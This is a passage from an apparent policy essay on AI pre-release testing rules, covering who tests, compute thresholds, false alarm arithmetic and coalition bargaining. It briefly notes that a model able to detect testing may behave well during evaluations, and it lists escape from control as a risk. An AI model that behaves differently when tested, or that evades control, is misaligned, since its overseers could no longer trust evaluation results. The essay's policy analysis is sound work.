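| Who tests? | The company, plus outside evaluators with exceptions | Independent evaluators "where appropriate" | The government, for up to 30 days, if the company agrees |
| What follows a failed test? | The company must cut the risk or hold the model back | Nothing specified | No power to refuse a release |
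| Will rivals comply? | The law behind it binds everyone who sells in the EU | The US, China, Google and Meta are outside | Voluntary |

### One clause, worked through

Suppose a coalition proposes the rule "a developer must pass an outside test before release". Many signers of the Pro-Human AI Declaration would probably support it. Many of the Paris signers probably would too, but only until they had to specify what it meant. The table lists who might object to each part of the rule and the drawbacks of defining that part.

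| Part of the clause | Likely objector | Obstacle | Remedy | Price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "A developer" | Small companies, and those that publish their weights | Groups rank the rules differently | Cover only models above a line for training compute, and revise it on a set date | Cheaper models of equal ability slip under the line between revisions |
| "must pass" | Companies that set their own risk limits | Groups rank the rules differently | A neutral body sets the pass mark by a deadline | Nobody knows in advance how strict it will be |
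| "an outside" | China, and companies guarding secrets | Groups dispute who decides | Each country's institute tests at home, with shared methods | Others must trust results they cannot repeat |
| "test" | Groups worried about jobs or bias | Signing costs them standing with members | Test only for catastrophic risks, and state that this approves of nothing else | These groups get little for their support |
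| "before release" | Companies that fear a slow tester | Groups dispute who decides | Release goes ahead if the tester misses a deadline | An overloaded tester lets a dangerous model through |
| No consequence stated | Companies that fear false alarms | Groups dispute who decides | A second test, then a court | More dangerous models get through |
| Silent on rivals | The leading companies and their governments | Groups doubt that others will comply | The duty starts once enough rivals have joined | Nobody is bound until then |
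| Silent on stricter laws | Members of Congress who want one national rule | Groups rank the rules differently | A floor, with states accepting one another's test results | Companies still face extra duties, and states lose control over testing |

A threshold for training compute needs revision because it goes out of date. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in its top tier. According to GCSP, South Korea's law and a Chinese standards framework use a reference point of 10²⁶, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would be above the European threshold but below that reference point. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today could be matched in two years with 2.5 × 10²⁵, and a threshold fixed at 10²⁶ would miss the newer model. But the side that wants a weaker rule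 can also use a scheduled revision to seek one, and Europe's last revision postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties.

A coalition would have to agree on which risks to test for. The GCSP article names four that it claims nobody disputes: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that escape control. It concedes, however, that loss of control is the most debated of the four. The European code's safety chapter singles out much the same risks. The Paris Call names cyber misuse, weapons and loss of control but leaves out manipulation, and American conservatives who worry about censorship would probably resist a test for it. Weapons and cyberattacks are the safest place to begin, although people who want a ban on superintelligence would consider loss of control the main reason to test at all.

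A failed test can easily be a false alarm. Suppose testers examine 1,000 models, 20 of them dangerous, with a test that catches 80 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly fails 5 percent of the safe ones. The test will fail 16 dangerous models and 49 safe ones, so about three out of four failures are false alarms. A company that expects this will refuse a rule that keeps a model off the market after a single failure. If the rule blocks a model only when it also fails a second, independent test, it stops about 13 dangerous models and two or three safe ones, but lets seven dangerous models through instead of four. A second test helps less with a model that can detect testing, because the model may behave well both times.

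The worry about rivals has a cost that can be put in numbers too. Suppose passing the test is worth 4 to a company, because customers trust the result, and the delay costs it 2. It also loses up to 10 in sales to rivals that skip the test, in proportion to their share *u* of the market. The company is willing to take the test when

4 ≥ 2 + 10*u*,

that is, when rivals with no more than a fifth of the market skip it. A clause that starts the duty once companies with 80 percent of the market have joined would meet that condition. But a single company with a quarter of the market could then stop the rule from ever starting. A government can avoid this by making the test a condition of selling in its territory, as the EU does with its own rules, since every seller there would face the same delay. That does nothing about a company that builds a model for other markets, or uses it only internally.

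With these trades the original sentence becomes a paragraph:

- Nobody may release a model above the training line until a recognized national institute has tested it for help with weapons and cyberattacks, or 30 days have passed.
- A model that fails two independent tests stays off the market unless a court rules otherwise.
- The duty begins once companies with 80 percent of the market have joined.
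- A neutral body sets the pass mark and revises the training line every year.
- The rule approves of nothing it leaves out, and any member may be stricter.

Most of the objectors in the table could accept that, but few would be enthusiastic. It still doesn't cover internal use, which the Paris Call at least mentions. Companies use their strongest models internally before they sell them, and a model that could escape control is dangerous at that stage too.

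### Which parts to settle first

Negotiators can postpone the pass mark and the training threshold more safely than the other issues, because both are matters of degree. The parties can agree on a value between their positions or let a neutral body decide.

A coalition should first agree on who does the testing. In Fearon's account, parties who expect others to cheat have no reason to bargain seriously and sign something vague, which fairly describes the Paris Call. Arguing over the pass mark is mostly wasted effort until governments and companies accept some way of checking one another's results. Small groups can start on this without waiting for the United States and China. In October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to explore coordinated evaluations and work together on technical standards, according to the UK Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). But they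 already trust each other, so their success would be little evidence that rivals could do the same.

For the American alliance, deciding whether states may pass stricter laws is just as urgent. Unions and civil liberties groups opposed the June draft in Congress because it displaced state laws, and they would presumably oppose any pass mark that did the same. Promising at the outset that the national standard is a minimum, which states may exceed, would keep these groups in the coalition. But it would put off members of Congress who want one national rule, unless the coalition could offer them something else, such as stronger federal powers or a single set of test results that every state accepts.

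### The case for several separate rules

Perhaps groups should not seek a common rule. Chatham House warns that the UN's consensus process tends toward the lowest common denominator, and others have criticized its Global Digital Compact for the same reason. A weak common text can legally override a stronger local one, as the June draft would have done to several state laws. A common rule that sets only a minimum standard avoids this, but a weak one can still use up political attention, as the Senate sponsors of the Kids Online Safety Act fear the House bill will.

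Separate rules also let people find out what works. Economists could measure the effect of phone pouches only because some schools adopted them and others did not. New York gives AI developers about 72 hours to report a serious incident, and the FRONTIER Act in Congress uses the same figure. If every country adopts the same test, they will all miss any danger it fails to detect.

The best evidence for this view is that separate rules are already converging without a treaty requiring it. GCSP lists testing before release in China, the United Arab Emirates and the EU, a voluntary version in the United States, and incident reporting in California, New York and China. But GCSP chose these examples to support its case for cooperation, and the voluntary US version, a 30-day preview, is very different from a test that a company has to pass.

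The reply is that some AI risks cross borders. If a chatbot harms children in one state, a law in that state can deal with most of the problem, and other states can watch and learn. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, people anywhere can download them and remove the model's safeguards. Testing in California does not protect people from a model published elsewhere that helps someone make a pathogen. Governments are also slow to burden their own developers while rivals race ahead, so separate rules on these risks will tend to be weak everywhere rather than usefully varied. Trying different rules in different countries is also a poor way to learn how to prevent a pandemic, because the disease would spread from countries with bad rules to countries with good ones.

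This argument supports a common rule only for the few risks that spread this way. It leaves labeling, hiring software and chatbots for children to separate laws, which fits well with a common rule that sets only a minimum standard. This arrangement suits the people who fear catastrophe better than the unions and parents in their coalition, who would have to win their own rules state by state.

Chatham House argues that binding rules may become possible only after a crisis, as with nuclear safety after Chernobyl and bank regulation after 2008. This is not always true, since European states signed their cloning protocol before anyone had cloned a baby. But it may well be true of the United States and China, whose leaders would have to give up more. Crises do not reliably produce good rules, as Chatham House concedes, and much depends on the preparation beforehand. Governments adopted conventions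 on reporting nuclear accidents and on helping one another after them just five months after the explosion at Chernobyl. They could move that fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on both subjects in the two years before the explosion.
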